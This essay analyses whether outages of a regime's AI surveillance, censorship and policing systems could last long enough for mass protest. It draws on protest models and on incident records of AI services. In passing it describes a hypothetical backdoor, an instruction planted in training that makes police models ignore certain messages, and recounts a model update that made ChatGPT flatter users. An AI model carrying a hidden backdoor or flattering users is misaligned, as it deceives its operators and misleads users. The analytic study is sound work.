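# How long an outage of a regime's AI surveillance and policing must last for mass protest to form

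## What an AI coercion outage is and how its length compares with the speed of protest

An AI coercion outage is a period in which the AI systems that a government uses to watch, censor, identify or police people stop working or become too unreliable to depend on. During an outage, opponents of the government might gather in numbers too large for the police to contain. Whether they could do so depends largely on whether the outage lasts long enough for people to hear of it and act.

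### What AI does in a coercive apparatus

China has the largest and best-documented apparatus of this sort. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that AI does much of the online censorship there, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. Companies still hire people to catch satire, coded speech and sudden shifts in what counts as sensitive. On the street, computer vision (AI that interprets images) matches faces on camera to police records. A Chinese police newspaper described a case in Hangzhou in which the city's system recognized a fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

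A match on one camera is of limited use until it is linked to the state's other data. A "city brain" is a platform that makes such links by pooling data from many agencies. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district drew on at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In 2023, a town in the district ordered software to detect crowds in real time and raise an alarm, which the town could pass on to the district. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines cameras, WiFi data and police checkpoints to flag people as risky before they have done anything, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* by Barez, Friend and colleagues. Police have also begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help direct their forces. In Yunnan province, they use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to predict where trouble will occur and move patrols there, according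 to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

The most ambitious design so far is Lenovo's Urban Super Intelligent System, which the computer maker introduced in March 2025, choosing Yichang and Wuyishan as the first cities. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes a single "superagent" that coordinates other AI agents, each with its own field, and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Humans still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. According to TMTPost's *Lenovo Bets Big on 'Super Intelligent Agents'*, Lenovo markets the system mainly for transport, health care, energy and tourism. Weber gives a hypothetical example of its use against protesters, in which the superagent has everyone at a demonstration identified and then barred from public transport.

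AI surveillance of protest also occurs outside China, including in democracies such as India. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports that the Indian government has used surveillance technology and AI against waves of student protest. *Explained* (Kava and Karunakaran) describes the use of facial recognition and camera-equipped smart glasses at protests in Delhi, which is now being challenged in court.

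Some of these claims are surely exaggerated, since vendors and officials both gain by overstating what their systems can do, as Ryan and colleagues warn. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that most police uses of DeepSeek were still pilots in late 2025 and that local police bureaus still relied on manpower. A regime that has handed less of its surveillance and policing to AI loses less in an outage.

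### Three ways for the systems to fail

The most obvious failure is a system going down. Screens go blank, searches return nothing, and banned posts stay up, so operators know at once and can start repairs.

A system can also keep running and give wrong outputs. Early versions of the Xinjiang platform classified some people as high-risk by mistake, and police had orders to follow it regardless. Even a system that works properly makes many errors when it searches for something rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. If its accuracy fell to 97 percent, the false flags would triple to about 30,000, but the system would still appear to be working normally. An error that made it miss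 people would be even harder to notice. Repairs cannot start until somebody notices the fault, so it may last much longer than a crash, but would-be protesters are unlikely to notice it either.

An outage can also happen when the system still runs, perhaps perfectly well, but its operators no longer trust it. If officials discover that someone has tampered with a model, or see it make a few absurd mistakes in a row, they may switch it off or require a human to check every alert. With human checks, alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that justified buying it. Proving that a model is sound is also harder than restarting a crashed server. Weber asks whether security officials will want to entrust public order to systems they do not fully understand.

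How much of the apparatus would fail together depends partly on how many functions rest on the same model family, meaning a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training. DeepSeek's models have spread widely. The company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and by February 10 Shenzhen had installed it on the city's government cloud, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Cheung and Lau found DeepSeek in military procurement, in police video analysis and in pilot tools that combine case data and advise officers on the ground. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), county governments should in principle use the same models as the level of government above them and not build their own. The guidelines name no model and do not single out the police.

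How far an outage spreads depends on what agencies share. If fifty police bureaus each run their own copy of a model on their own servers, a server crash stops only one bureau, but if they all rely on one provincial computing center, a crash there stops all fifty. A flaw inside the model, such as a hidden instruction that somebody planted during training, is present in every copy, so if one bureau discovered it, the other forty-nine would have a reason to doubt their own.

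A partial outage looks more likely than a total, simultaneous one, which is the extreme case. Facial recognition matured years before the current language models and does not depend on them, so a DeepSeek failure might disable the tools that interpret matches and suggest patrols while cameras kept matching faces. Chinese cities also bought systems from different firms, and these often do not work together, which is inconvenient for the state day to day but gives it some protection against a widespread failure. The guidelines themselves suggest checking outputs across several models.

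### The timing comparison

Three durations decide whether an outage gives protesters a chance.

Restoration time is the time from a system's failure until it again does the work the regime most needs, which may be well before full repair. Engineers might try rolling the system back to an earlier version that worked and diagnose the failure later. They might also restore face matching around the capital's main squares before restoring it in the provinces.

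Notice time runs from the failure until enough opponents know of it and know that others know. Someone whose forbidden post stays up all morning has learned something, but she has no reason to think her neighbors have learned it too, and she won't protest alone. She needs common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that others know it, and so on. Until then, the regime benefits from residual deterrence, the obedience that continues after enforcement has stopped because people do not know, or do not trust, that it has. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of AI's power over a population already works this way, through people's belief that they might be under watch at any moment, and that belief does not end when the servers fail.

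Mobilization time begins with that shared knowledge and ends when crowds or strikes are too large for the remaining forces to contain. It depends partly on people's participation thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she joins.

A window is a period in which mass mobilization can pass the point of containment before coercion returns. It exists only if

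restoration time > notice time + mobilization time.

In an example with invented numbers, the systems fail on a quiet Monday and the restoration time is 24 hours. If the news takes 10 hours to become common knowledge and the crowds need another 48 to grow, protesters need 58 hours, which is 34 more than they have. If the same failure happens when tens of thousands of people are already in the streets over something else, the news might spread through the crowd in two hours and the crowd might grow too large to contain in six more, leaving protesters 16 hours to spare. So no single number of hours applies to every regime on every day, because the time protesters need depends partly on whether unrest is already under way when the systems fail.

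The inequality is a necessary condition for the outage itself to enable mass protest, but not a sufficient one, since people may have plenty of time and still stay home. Protests can also form without an outage. In November 2022, while the surveillance systems were in place, thousands of people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets in the "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns. Two years later, officials in Henan province monitored students' mass night-time bicycle rides for weeks but, Weber notes, were still surprised when tens of thousands of riders clogged the highway.

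One complication in this comparison is the fallback force, meaning the police, soldiers, militia and informers who can repress without the failed systems. China's is very large, and Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei's judgment that informers, more than cameras or AI, have allowed Beijing to suppress dissent. A strong fallback force can contain larger crowds, so a protest needs more people to become uncontainable and mobilization time is longer. If the force is strong enough, no outage will last long enough for a crowd to reach that size.

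The other is retrospective identification, which means using stored video, phone records or informers to find and punish protesters after the system is restored. After the White Paper protests, Chinese authorities traced people who had covered their faces and had no contact with police on the day, and visited them at home. Cameras may keep recording while the analysis software is down. A protester who knows this will expect that an outage may only delay punishment, unless the protest succeeds or the recordings are lost. She will therefore want more companions before she goes out, which further lengthens mobilization time.

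### Evidence that facial recognition reduces protest

All this assumes that the AI suppresses protest. The best statistical evidence that it does comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compares unrest in China with public-security contracts awarded to facial-recognition firms. It uses 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports, and 28,023 such contracts, identified among almost three million government procurement contracts.

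Unrest prompts police to buy AI. The economists found that when unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its police AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Because restless places end up with more of the technology, a simple comparison of places with more and less AI would mislead. It could make the technology look as if it had no effect on unrest or even increased it.

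Their way around the problem was the weather. Conditions on the day help to decide whether a brewing protest comes off, and police do not control them. A statistical procedure picked out, from 18 weather measures and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, those that best predicted local unrest. The economists then asked whether protest-friendly weather produced less protest where police had already accumulated more AI. In simplified form the model is

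unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (favorable weather) + c × (favorable weather × AI stock) + controls,

where the AI stock is what police had bought up to the previous quarter and the controls absorb lasting differences between prefectures and nationwide changes over time. The number of interest is c. In the baseline estimate b is about 0.92 and c about −0.23. So where the AI stock is one standard deviation above average, the push that favorable weather gives to unrest falls from 0.92 to 0.69, a cut of a quarter. When police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the cut was at least a half.

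Two checks strengthen the finding. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies showed no such effect, so the result does not merely reflect modern or well-run local governments. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect either, which suggests that during an outage, cameras that keep filming while the matching software is down may hold back little protest on the day. The main estimate is not very precise, though. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in some versions and only at the looser 10 percent level in others.

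Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened. This is compatible with the previous finding, since protest can grow more slowly than it otherwise would have, and Carrozza and colleagues allow for that. But the rise is evidence against the idea that AI alone holds back protest.

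The larger difficulty is that *AI-tocracy* measures the effect of having the technology, whereas an outage is a temporary loss of it. The study also compares quarters rather than hours. By the time a prefecture has built up a large stock of police AI, the authorities have had years to track down organizers and residents have had years to learn caution, and an outage would not undo either. On this reasoning, a short outage would lead to much less protest than the estimates suggest. But the study also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A force that has reduced its patrols might cope worse during an outage than one that never had AI. The data cannot show which effect is larger. They also cover an earlier generation of facial recognition, not later language models and agents.

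Nobody has documented a case in which a regime's coercive AI failed during unrest and came back at a known hour, with a record of what the crowds did in between. The answer therefore has to be pieced together from several kinds of evidence. Formal models of protest show what a brief lapse in repression can set off. Records of large computer failures show how long restoration takes, and dated uprisings and general strikes show how fast people have mobilized. Power blackouts and network shutdowns, in which a government deliberately cuts internet or telephone service on a large scale, show what crowds do when electricity or communications suddenly go. Research on deterrence bears on whether people notice that monitoring has stopped. The closest cases are attempts in Belarus and Iran to disable police and surveillance systems.

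## What formal models of protest say about short lapses in repression

How fast a crowd grows depends largely on what people expect others to do, and social scientists have modeled this since the 1970s. Their models cover riots, revolutions and currency crises, not AI, but each includes something that an outage of AI coercion would change, such as the risk of arrest or the number of people needed to overwhelm the police. The models describe the order in which people join and the point at which joining stops, but not how many hours this takes.

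### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. Most people wait for others because the chance of arrest falls as a riot grows. In his example, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

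Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join just one person, so the riot ends there. Although the two crowds are almost identical, a newspaper would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

Stated generally, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting after t steps, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

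r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r.

Granovetter also found this fragility in less artificial crowds. When thresholds follow a bell curve with a fixed average of 25, no more than about six people riot if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly all 100 riot if it is just above. He also considered crowds drawn at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly, as in his first example. About 37 percent of such crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So over half of them produce one rioter or none, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot.

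A longer outage helps protesters partly by leaving time for more gatherings. If each gathering had a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a figure Granovetter uses for illustration, ten gatherings would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. This assumes that seeing one gathering fail doesn't make people less willing to try another.

Thresholds also depend on the situation. Granovetter notes that the arrival of a large police force can make joining much riskier, so the failure of police systems should lower many people's thresholds. Suppose an outage lowers every threshold above zero by one in the stalled crowd, whose thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The instigator acts, and the two people who now need only one companion join in. If the police systems then come back and thresholds return to their old values, the riot still spreads to everyone, because three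 rioters are enough for the person with threshold 3, four are enough for the person with threshold 4, and so on. The outage covers only the first two of the 99 steps it takes for everyone to join.

So a brief lapse can be enough if it carries a crowd across a gap that was holding it back. But the example makes rioting look easier than it would be, because it leaves out arrests, and the police could easily arrest three people once their systems came back. A real crowd would have to cross the gap and also grow too large for the police to stop before then.

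A long lapse can also fail to produce a protest. If the boldest person in the square will join only after 10 others have, and the outage lowers that threshold to 9, nobody will start however long the systems stay down.

### Opposition that people hide

People in a dictatorship conceal their willingness to protest, so they cannot easily tell how willing others are. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Supporting the government in public brings rewards and avoids punishment, but people who do so against their convictions, which Kuran calls preference falsification, suffer psychologically. As the opposition's expected support grows, siding with it becomes more rewarding, and those who most dislike the government are the first to switch.

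The share of people who side with the opposition therefore depends on the share that people expect to do so, and the situation is stable only when the two match. One of Kuran's examples has a stable point at zero, where nobody expects opposition and nobody offers any, and a tipping point at 20 percent. If an event convinced people that more than a fifth of them (weighted by influence) would side with the opposition, more would join, which would raise expectations further, until everyone had switched. If they expected less than a fifth, support would fall back to zero.

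When repression eases, people with a milder private dislike of the regime become willing to support the opposition publicly. In Kuran's diagrams, the effect depends on the society. If it is already close to tipping, a modest further change makes zero support for the opposition unstable, and support climbs to 100 percent. In a society with less private discontent, even a dramatic change raises support only from zero to 5 percent, because the next people would join only if more than 5 percent already had. The change in this example is permanent, so a longer lapse would not raise support further.

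As historical support, Kuran argues that lighter repression helped set off the French and Iranian revolutions. The Shah of Iran gave the press more freedom and allowed civilians open trials in military tribunals. But these were deliberate, public policies, whereas a government would try to hide and repair an outage. Kuran also chose revolutions that happened, so his cases cannot show how often governments have eased repression without setting off a revolution.

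In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argued that before the East European governments fell in 1989, many people hid their dislike of them. This misled everyone, including the people hiding it, about the chances of an uprising. If this is right, neither the police nor the opposition would know at the start of an outage how close the country was to an uprising.

### The size of a protest as news

Protests can reveal what people have been hiding. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, analyzes 42 Monday demonstrations in the East German city of Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which each turnout gives the public new evidence about how bad the regime is and so affects who comes next. In her theory, the political effect of a protest depends on how far its turnout exceeds or falls short of what people expected, so a small unexpected crowd can matter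 more than a huge expected one. Turnout by moderates matters most, because people discount extremists, who would have protested anyway.

A publicly known outage may encourage people to protest, but it also makes their turnout weaker evidence of discontent. People expect a larger crowd when they know the cameras are down, so they learn less from a crowd of 5,000 than they would under full surveillance. An outage nobody has heard of avoids this problem but doesn't encourage anyone to come. The effect of an outage also depends on how often protests happen. In Leipzig, the public got new evidence on Mondays, so an outage of a few hours would have covered one demonstration at most.

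Lohmann notes that a more complex model would let people judge how repressive the regime is from their encounters with the police. This could matter during an outage, since a slow or confused police response may be the first sign of the outage that a crowd sees.

Why anyone goes first is an old puzzle, because protest is dangerous and one more person hardly changes the result. Lohmann has argued that many protests resemble voluntary, costly contributions to a public good, and that some people rationally take part in games of that kind. The first few protesters therefore need not be irrational, though this does not establish how many there would be.

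### Why it matters that others know

Suppose Ana and Ben would each protest if the other did, and both have noticed that the police cameras have stopped working. Ana does not know that Ben has noticed, so she expects him to stay home and stays home herself. A friend then tells each of them separately that the other has noticed. Ben still does not know that Ana has been told, so he thinks she may still expect him to stay home. If she does, she will stay home, and so should he. More private messages would leave the same kind of doubt about what each knows of the other's knowledge. If a loudspeaker announces the news while both are standing in the same square, it becomes common knowledge at once: each knows the other heard it, knows the other knows this, and so on. Similarly, if a police line visibly fails to act in front of a crowd, the lapse could become common knowledge faster than it would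 through even a very large number of private messages.

In a version of the threshold model where people tell one another their thresholds through a social network, strong ties help a revolt more when thresholds are low, and weak ties help more when thresholds are high. A protest that needs only a handful of people can form among close friends, but one that needs thousands depends on acquaintances who connect separate circles. Heavy surveillance presumably raises thresholds, so the regime's opponents would depend on weak ties, many of which run through the online platforms that the regime censors with AI. If so, an outage that stopped both censorship and face matching would help them far more than one that stopped only face matching.

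Even common knowledge of the outage may not be enough to produce a mass protest, because people who hear that the cameras have failed still don't learn how dissatisfied others are with the regime, or when, where and how to protest. Little's *Communication Technology and Protest* distinguishes between these two kinds of information.

### Games of regime change

Economists have studied the same problem with games in which everyone decides at once. Let θ be the regime's strength, meaning the share of the population that must attack to bring it down. Those who stay home get nothing. Those who attack gain 1 − c if the regime falls and lose c if it survives, where c is between 0 and 1. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only for people who think the probability that the regime falls is at least c.

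If everyone knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, the game has two possible outcomes. Either everyone attacks and the regime falls, or nobody does and it stands. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed a version in which each person has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, set out this game before extending it. When the private estimates are accurate enough compared with what everyone believed beforehand, only one outcome survives. As the errors shrink toward zero, the regime falls if

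θ < 1 − c

and survives if θ is larger.

If c is 0.8, a regime will fall only if fewer than 20 percent of the population could topple it. If an outage lowered c to 0.7, that limit would rise to 30 percent. A regime with a strength (θ) of 0.25 would go from complete calm to a mass uprising, while one with a strength of 0.5 would see no change. An outage might also reduce θ, because police without their usual tools can handle fewer people.

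The regime can influence what people believe about its strength. In a model by the economist Chris Edmond, cited by Angeletos and colleagues, a dictator does this by manipulating people's private signals. A government would have strong reason to do the same during an outage, for instance by parading its riot police or announcing arrests it had made the week before.

In the Morris and Shin game, people can attack only once. Angeletos and colleagues let them attack repeatedly and gather more private information over time. Suppose the first attack would have toppled any regime with a strength below 0.3, and it fails. Everyone now knows that the regime is stronger than that, and knows that everyone else knows it. This discourages a second attempt, and people may never try again. New private information can gradually outweigh what they learned from the failure, making another attack possible but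 not certain. The slower that information arrives, the longer people go without attacking after the largest attack that was possible at the time. A regime's strength may therefore determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or how often people attack.

This undermines the earlier calculation, which treated the ten gatherings as independent attempts. If the first two failed publicly, the next eight would probably be smaller. But when people in Angeletos and colleagues' model can see roughly how large the previous attack was, a failed attack can lead to another immediately, because a large turnout is evidence that the regime is weak.

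The model also includes shocks that temporarily change the number of attackers needed to topple the regime. A widely known outage would be such a shock. It could end a quiet period without any change in how people feel about the government, and a large enough shock would make some attack inevitable. But an uprising that failed during a known outage would discourage people more than an ordinary failure, because they would conclude that a regime able to survive with its systems down must be even stronger when those systems work. If people did not know about the outage, they would learn less from the failure, since they could not tell whether the regime was strong or had only been lucky that day.

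### Turning steps into hours

A "step" in these models might be a minute or a month. To compare protest with an outage, one has to assume a speed of growth, and the numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that 1,000 people come out first, that the remaining forces lose control at 100,000, and that the crowd doubles every 12 hours. Then

mobilization time = doubling time × log₂(number needed ÷ number at the start).

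A protest must double about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to grow from 1,000 to 100,000 people. This takes about 80 hours if it doubles every 12 hours, and about 20 hours if it doubles every 3 hours. Neither figure includes the time people take to notice the outage.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 100,000 | Crowd after a 7-hour outage, with no notice time | Hours left for notice in a 10-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
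| 12 hours | about 80 hours | about 1,500 | about 160 |
| 3 hours | about 20 hours | about 5,000 | about 220 |

On these assumptions, a 7-hour outage is far too short for mass protest to form at either speed, even if everyone learns of it instantly. A 10-day outage is more than long enough at both speeds.

The length of outage needed depends more on how fast the crowd grows than on how many people the forces can contain. If the forces could contain 200,000 people instead of 100,000, the crowd would need only one more doubling, but if it grew half as fast, it would need twice as long. Starting with 10,000 people instead of 1,000 would save about 40 hours at the slower growth rate and 10 at the faster. Even if people noticed the outage immediately, 7 hours would be enough only if the first 1,000 protesters doubled about every 63 minutes. If the crowd doubled every 3 hours, about 20,000 people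 would have to be in the streets when the systems failed. An outage this short therefore matters mainly when a large protest is already under way.

Steady doubling is a strong assumption. In a threshold model, it requires that at every size the crowd reaches, twice that many people are willing to protest in a crowd of that size. A gap in thresholds anywhere between 1,000 and 100,000 would stop the growth, as it did in Granovetter's square. Real crowds also shrink overnight as people go home to sleep.

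A crowd can also form all at once instead of by doubling, and in game-theoretic models of regime change everyone acts at the same time. If an opposition had already agreed to meet in a particular square at noon on the day after any failure, mobilization might take little longer than the journey there, and most of the delay would be the time people took to notice the failure. The opposition would have to make that agreement without being detected while the surveillance systems were still working.

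The crowd size needed also depends on whether the protest must outlast the outage, which the single figure of 100,000 does not show. Police might be unable to contain a crowd during the outage but able to contain it once their systems return. A protest that has to continue after that point needs a crowd too large for the restored force to contain.

### Punishment after the systems return

The cost c in the regime-change game includes more than the risk of arrest on the day. Let G be what a person expects to gain by taking part in a successful uprising, and let L be the punishment he or she expects if the regime survives, with the chance of being caught already included. Suppose also that nobody suffers punishment if the regime falls. Then protesting is worthwhile if the probability of its falling is at least

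c = L ÷ (G + L).

In an example with invented numbers, a successful uprising is worth 1 to a protester and punishment is worth −5. On a normal day, the chance of punishment if the regime survives is 80 percent, so L is 4 and c is 0.8. Now suppose the police systems fail, but the cameras keep recording and everyone expects the analysts to be back within a day. Protesters are less likely to be arrested on the spot but no less likely to be identified later, so the overall chance of punishment falls only to 60 percent. L is then 3 and c is 0.75, which means the protester needs to be 75 percent sure that the regime will fall, rather than 80 percent. If the outage had also destroyed the recordings and cut the chance of punishment to 10 percent, c would be about 0.33.

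With very accurate private information, the strongest regime that would fall has a θ of 1 − c. That threshold rises from 0.20 on a normal day to only 0.25 if the video survives, but to about 0.67 if it is lost. On these numbers, losing the recordings matters far more than losing the live system. The length of the outage has little effect on the threshold, because a 10-day failure with every recording intact reduces later punishment little more than a 7-hour one does, although it gives people longer to bring the regime down.

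Expectations about the regime's survival can be self-fulfilling. If everyone thinks the regime will survive the week, few people protest and it does survive. Stored video stops deterring people once they all think the regime won't be around to use it. Fear may even lead people to join the opposition. Kuran describes how Iranian government workers went on strike in growing numbers as the revolution advanced, partly because they expected the victors to punish the Shah's supporters.

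During a short outage, the expectation of later punishment is probably the greatest obstacle to protest. Even people who know at once that the cameras have stopped have little reason to take the risk if they expect engineers to fix them by evening.

### Quantities that the models leave open

Granovetter acknowledges that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. The closest thing to a test he reports is David Dozier's study of how family planning spread in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods, but below that level it did worse than they did. Granovetter adds that some of the characteristics could not have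 been measured in advance. Dozier also knew the month in which each woman first adopted family planning, but nobody has a comparable record of when people under a dictatorship became willing to protest.

It is also unknown how far an outage would lower thresholds, or how large a crowd a given fallback force can contain. c depends on how likely people think they are to be punished later, and they have good reason to hide that belief from anyone who asks. The doubling time is easier to study because records of past uprisings give dates and rough crowd sizes.

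## How long failed computer systems take to restore

How long engineers need to restore a failed system depends mostly on what went wrong. No government publishes a record of failures in its police AI, so the evidence comes from AI companies, cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power) and civil government systems. In those records, a service that has only stopped responding usually comes back within hours, but restoring systems after a data center fire can take months.

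### Failures of a running service

In the mildest failures, servers stop responding or return errors, but nothing is destroyed. DeepSeek, whose models Chinese police have started to use, apparently had an outage of this kind on the night of March 29–30, 2026. According to Pulsetic's *DeepSeek Status · History · Incident #718* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, it started at 9:35 p.m. Engineers had identified a problem by 10:28 and declared it resolved at 11:23. The website and app failed again at 12:20 a.m., and this second incident lasted until 10:33 a.m., according to Pulsetic's *DeepSeek Status · History · Incident #703* (2026).

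News reports disagree about how long DeepSeek's outage lasted. *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (Baptista, 2026) gave 7 hours and 13 minutes, the time DeepSeek's status page showed as a "major outage". Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026) gave more than 10 hours, based on the magazine's own tests. Almost 13 hours passed between the first failure and the final repair. The shortest figure probably leaves out hours when the service was partly working. The difference between a partial and a total outage would matter to a police force, since a system that answers only some queries may still be good enough to find a protest organizer.

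DeepSeek did not say what caused the outage. Its website had not had a major outage longer than two hours since the company became famous in early 2025, Baptista reports, although the API that other companies' software uses to access its models had day-long outages in late January 2025. Another long outage, on October 15, 2026, lasted from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m., according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026).

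These outages did not necessarily affect the police. A bureau that runs its own copy of a DeepSeek model on a government cloud can still use it when the public chatbot goes down, and its system does not have to serve millions of users at once. The chatbot's outages are therefore better evidence of how long engineers take to restore such a service than of how often a police system would fail.

An operator that uses several AI providers can still lose them all at once. On the morning of September 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok were all down at the same time. Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but three at once is unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times, all Pacific. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., and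 a second round of errors came later. Claude's problems were over by 9:16 a.m. Some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee.

Nobody has confirmed that the Claude, Grok and OpenAI outages had a common cause. Claude and Grok may have shared one. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologized to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic may have been one of them, since *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that June that Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. But Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault. If a fault in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok, then two competing products failed because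 they shared a data center, and the same could happen to two police agencies that buy from different vendors.

Public status pages cover only the failures that customers notice, but two studies by Microsoft researchers draw on the company's internal records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. About 96 percent affected only one endpoint, an address where software sends its requests to a model. About 60 percent began in the program that runs the model, mostly because requests took too long or the machines ran out of capacity. In almost half of the incidents, engineers only monitored the problem, typically because it was clearing up by itself.

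The slower incidents took days. A quarter of them lasted more than about 32 hours in April and about 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise to manual work. Engineers made an emergency change to code or settings in 28 percent of incidents, and those incidents took longest because the engineers had to test the change first. Restarting faulty machines or sending requests to healthy ones was faster.

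These times run from the start of an incident until engineers had it under control. An incident might affect only some requests, so a service was not necessarily down for the full 49 hours. The sample includes no incidents from the two most critical levels on Microsoft's scale, so it may miss the widest failures. That gap may skew the figure of 96 percent, though the figure fits the earlier expectation that a partial outage is more likely than a total one.

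*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's generative AI incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number of incidents from its other cloud services. The paper gives times in an arbitrary unit to keep the real ones confidential. The AI incidents took 1.12 units on average to bring under control, about 70 percent longer than the 0.65 units for the others. They took longer whichever type of fix engineers used.

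AI incidents took longer to fix than others partly because AI faults are harder to detect. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the AI incidents and 13.7 percent of the others, and incidents that people reported took longer to fix. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms. Once engineers knew of a fault, they often struggled to find its source, because the same strange output can come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's mistake. But nearly half of the AI services were still in development or on trial, so the gap in repair times may have narrowed since.

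### Faults in a model's behavior

A model can run without interruption and still give bad answers. In 14.5 percent of the high-severity AI incidents that Chen and colleagues analyzed in depth, the service returned a bad answer, or a content filter blocked harmless text or let harmful text through. People may take longer to recognize such a fault than to fix it.

In April 2025, OpenAI took roughly four days to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and more than half of that time passed before it changed anything. The update, which it finished releasing on April 25, made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. By the company's account, its tests before release had not caught the problem, and staff spent the two days after the release watching how people used the new version. Late on Sunday, April 27, they changed the standing instructions the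 model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Anthropic took much longer to fix three bugs that summer in the systems that run its Claude models. According to the company's own account, the first bug appeared on August 5, 2025, and sent a small share of requests to the wrong type of server. The other two appeared in late August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Because the bugs overlapped and affected users differently, the complaints seemed to contradict one another, and the company's routine tests did not detect the decline in quality. Engineers made the first repairs in early September and finished in the middle of the month, about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

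Rollback was quick for OpenAI because a clean earlier version existed. Engineers who have one can restore service without understanding the fault. They need the old version's files, enough servers to run it and a way of sending requests to it. In Chen and colleagues' sample of high-severity AI incidents at Microsoft, bugs in code caused 21.5 percent of incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent by changing code. They ended 15.2 percent by undoing a recent change, which restored the service and let them look for the bug afterward. A police force might likewise return to last month's model within a day.

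Rolling back to an older version only works if somebody knows when the fault began. Anthropic's engineers could not roll back the faulty changes until they had identified them. The older version must also be free of the fault, and it may not be if the flaw is in the model itself.

Suppose the fifty police bureaus in the earlier example all use a model with a hidden instruction, planted in training, to ignore any message containing a certain phrase. If each bureau keeps its current copy and three older ones, all 200 copies may well contain the instruction, in which case restoring an older copy would not remove it.

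If engineers knew the phrase, they could write a rule, perhaps within the hour, that sends every message containing it to a human censor. If they knew only that the model was unsafe, they would have to replace it. A Chinese bureau could switch to a model from another developer, such as Alibaba or Moonshot, but it would have to connect the new model to its databases, rewrite its instructions and test it on real cases. That might take days for a tool that summarizes reports and weeks for one that helps to direct patrols. Training a new model from scratch would take longer. These times are guesses, since nobody has reported a government going through this.

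Officials could also keep using a model they no longer trust. A police chief with a crowd outside might prefer doubtful advice to none. Bureaus could instead switch off the language model and keep older tools that do not depend on it, such as face matching. A flaw in every copy of the model could therefore take the longest to remove and still leave the police with most of what they need when a crowd gathers.

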